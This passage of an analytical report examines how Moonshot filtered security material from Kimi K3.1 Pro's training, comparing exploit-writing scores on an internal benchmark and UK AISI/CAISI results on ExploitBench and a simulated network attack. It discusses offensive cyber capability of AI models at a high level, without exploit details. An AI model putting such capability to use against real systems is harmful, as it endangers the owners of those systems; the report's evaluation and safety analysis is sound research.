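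The model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities rose steadily as Moonshot scaled up this training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the ability to security-related text in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Maier adds that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. But the security tasks were direct practice at security work, so the ability was not purely a by-product of ordinary programming.

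For the open release, Moonshot removed security-related material from both stages and kept general coding tasks. It compared the result with a version trained the same way without the filter. Antipov (2026) identifies the test as xdev-bench-hard in the Russian news report *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*. Moonshot built the test for internal use from real vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has up to three attempts to write an exploit that takes control of the program in an isolated environment. The table also includes the score that Moonshot measured for a rival open model, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

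| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, filtered (the released version) | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5 |

Moonshot prepared the tasks, pointed the model towards the flaw and set no strict limit on time or the amount of text it could produce. As Antipov points out, the score of 81% therefore does not mean that the model could break into 81% of programs chosen at random.

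### How much the filter removed

The unfiltered version scored 57.2 points more than Kimi K3. Filtering removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth of the gain.

Percentage points can understate a change near the top of a scale. The filtered model failed on 19% of the tasks and the unfiltered one on 9.5%, so filtering doubled the failure rate. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) use a scale that allows for this. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), 400 points stand for a tenfold increase in a model's odds of solving a task. The distance between two models with success rates $p_0$ and $p_1$ is then

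$$400 \, \log_{10} \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

With this conversion, Moonshot's figures place the unfiltered version about 510 points above Kimi K3 and the filtered version about 370 points above it, so filtering removed 27% of the gain. The conversion is rough because the two institutes also account for how hard each task is.

Both estimates seem to depend on very few tasks. All four scores in the table match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (7, 17, 18 and 19), so the test probably has only 21 tasks, and the filtered version probably solved two fewer because of the filtering. If the versions differed only on those two tasks, the filtered version would do worse on both by chance one time in four. The true effect could be close to zero or much larger than a sixth.

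The released model's lead over Kimi K3 is much harder to attribute to chance, since it is about ten tasks. The model gained this lead even though Moonshot had tried to remove security material from the extra training. According to Antipov, the company's explanation is that a model automatically gets better at hacking as it improves at programming, finding errors and carrying out long sequences of actions. This fits the fact that in a long attack, a small increase in reliability at each step has a large effect on the chance of success.

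There are other possible explanations. The filter may have missed a lot of security material. Maier notes that Moonshot gave no information about its training data, so outsiders cannot judge how much of this material there was or how much remained. K3.1 Pro also started from Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks. Filtering the later stages could not remove what K3 had learned earlier, and further training of any kind may have helped the model use it. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, filtered the data from the start of pretraining. Moonshot tested what happens when a developer stops teaching a skill, which is easier to do but provides less evidence about a model that was never trained on the subject.

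Moonshot's test may also understate the filter's effect, because it supplies the code and a hint about the flaw. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one when the prompt contained the missing facts. Filtering might reduce performance more if the model had to find the flaw unaided.

### The cost to benign skills and the cost of recovery

Moonshot AI says the filtered model is still strong at ordinary programming. It reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for Kimi K3. Maier cautions that Moonshot chose the conditions and took some rivals' scores from other sources, so the comparisons with rival models are not like for like.

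These figures show that a model can become much better at coding after its developer removes security material. They don't show whether the removal reduced the model's coding ability, because that would require a comparison with an unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro. For example, extra training could have raised the coding score by eight points while filtering lowered it by three. The published gain over Kimi K3 would be the same if training had added five points and filtering had no effect.

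Accounts of the release give no score for defensive skill, the closest related domain. Moonshot wanted to preserve this skill. According to AsiaOne, the company argues that open-weight models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. But Antipov reports that the removed material included text about searching for vulnerabilities, which defenders would also want a model to learn from. The model therefore probably lost some defensive skill. Asking both versions to find and repair the same flaws would measure the loss.

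Antipov writes that Moonshot has given no independent evidence that the reduction lasts, and that nobody yet knows how hard it would be for others to restore the ability. There are reasons to expect it to be easy. The released model has only 9.5 points to regain, and it already has the programming skill that most cybersecurity work requires. Software and reports of its past flaws are largely public, so fine-tuning data would probably be less of an obstacle than in biology.

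The missing test could follow OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss for hacking, although that work had no unfiltered version for comparison. Running the same fine-tuning on the filtered and unfiltered versions of K3.1 Pro would show how quickly the filtered version catches up at hacking. Teaching both versions an unfamiliar programming language would show whether filtering had affected the ability to learn other skills.

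Moonshot said it did not want its weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne, which is a more modest aim than making hacking unlearnable. Maier reports the company's claim that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This aim sets a limit relative to other models, so the limit rises whenever they improve. Small differences can matter under such a rule. On Moonshot's test, the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, while the released version scored below it. If the test does have 21 tasks, the unfiltered version solved one more task than V4.1-Flash and the released version solved one fewer.

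### Hacking ability and general coding ability

Kimi K3's results suggest that hacking ability depends on more than programming ability. The model did well on coding tests, and The Decoder reports that it came close to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks. But UK AISI and CAISI found it far behind the leading US models at cyberattacks.

The two institutes used a public benchmark, ExploitBench, and a simulation, The Last Ones. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks about recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Models earn credit for each milestone between reproducing a fault and taking control of the target. The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours. The average ExploitBench score for the US models comes from *China’s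 Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score (%) | 32.2 | 76.2 on average |
| ExploitBench tasks that ended in control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

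The assessment was preliminary. ExploitBench alone determined Kimi K3's place on the institutes' overall scale, so the margin of error is wide. The simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off an alarm, and contained a path its builders had deliberately included. Another outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, found the model strong on narrow technical tasks, so a model's measured cyber skill also depends on the kind of task evaluators choose.

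Kimi K3's hacking scores lagged behind its coding scores, which suggests that a model can be good at coding without being equally good at hacking. That is encouraging for selective blocking, but the gap may have another explanation. The Decoder says that Kimi K3's mathematics lagged in the same way. The model may simply be less capable overall than its scores on popular benchmarks suggest, and this weakness may show up in difficult attacks and difficult mathematics.

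K3.1 Pro's results support this second reading. If Kimi K3 had been poor at hacking mainly because it lacked security training, further training without security material should have helped it little. Instead, its score on Moonshot's hacking test rose by almost 48 points, while its score on long coding projects rose by about five. The tests use different scales, so the ratio of the two gains means little, but nobody could have predicted the jump in hacking from the coding score alone.

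The tests also differ in difficulty. Kimi K3 took control of the target in a third of Moonshot's tasks but in none of ExploitBench's 41. Its score of about 32% on ExploitBench came entirely from credit for earlier milestones, and is close to its 33.3% on Moonshot's test only by coincidence. K3.1 Pro's 81% on Moonshot's test therefore does not show that it matches US models that averaged 76% on ExploitBench.

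UK AISI and CAISI do not report how strongly cyber scores correlate with general coding ability. That correlation would help developers anticipate risk, but it would be weak evidence on whether the skills can be separated. Companies with more data and computation usually train models that are better at everything, so the two scores would rise together even if the skills had nothing in common. Moonshot's method addresses the question more directly because it changes only the security material in training.

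### Offensive knowledge that might be withheld

Some offensive knowledge is specialised, and a developer may be able to keep it out of a model. Results on ExploitBench hint at which knowledge this is. Kimi K3 completed some of the early milestones, which a defender also needs to confirm and understand a fault, but it never reached the last one. The leading US models reached it in about half of the tasks. If the last milestone requires precise knowledge of a particular program's defences, a model without that knowledge could be good at diagnosing flaws but poor at exploiting them, which is what a developer would want.

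GRAM and TAR removed specialised cyber knowledge only in a narrow sense. GRAM made a model worse at predicting text about cybersecurity, and TAR made a model worse at answering multiple-choice questions about it. A model could do badly at both tasks and still work out an exploit from source code it was given.

K3.1 Pro is the main evidence against a lasting barrier at the last step. Moonshot's tasks require the model to take control of the target, and the filtered version still did so in 81% of them. However, the hints and easier targets may have removed the need for specialised knowledge. Testing the same two versions on ExploitBench could help to settle this. If filtering mainly reduced success at the final milestone, that would suggest it had removed knowledge specific to attack. If it reduced success by a similar amount at every milestone, it would have damaged defensive work as well.

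Even a successful filter would have limits in cybersecurity. Details of individual flaws become public and go out of date, and an AI agent with web access can look up new ones. A model trained to find errors in general could still use those details.

### Separate models for defenders

A developer who cannot remove a model's attack skills without also removing its defence skills can try to limit who uses the model. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic limits its Mythos 5 model to a small number of companies in a programme called Glasswing, which helps makers of critical infrastructure find and repair vulnerabilities. It describes Mythos 5 as reportedly the most capable model at cyber tasks, and says that the more widely available Fable 5 is based on it. Other companies have built models specifically for security work. OpenAI announced one called GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026, and *Kimi K3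 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a news digest, mentions Microsoft's MAI-Cyber-1-Flash.

These arrangements can work even if the public model has the skill. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' external safeguards for their tests, but the public versions have them on. The high scores therefore show that the ability is in the weights, and that the companies rely at least partly on controls around the model to limit who can use that ability. Those controls would no longer apply if the weights became public. Kimi K3 lacked comparable protection, since its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the evaluation.

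An open-weight developer could instead publish a filtered model and give trusted defenders an unfiltered one. Moonshot trained both versions, so the approach is practical. But its value depends on how much stronger the unfiltered model is. The unfiltered model scored 90.5% and the filtered one 81%, a gap that would give defenders little advantage over attackers.

Restricted access also has a drawback for defence. A programme for a few large companies leaves out the small organisations with old software that Moonshot mentions in its case for open weights. They would have to rely on the public model, so they would be affected if filtering reduced its defensive skill.
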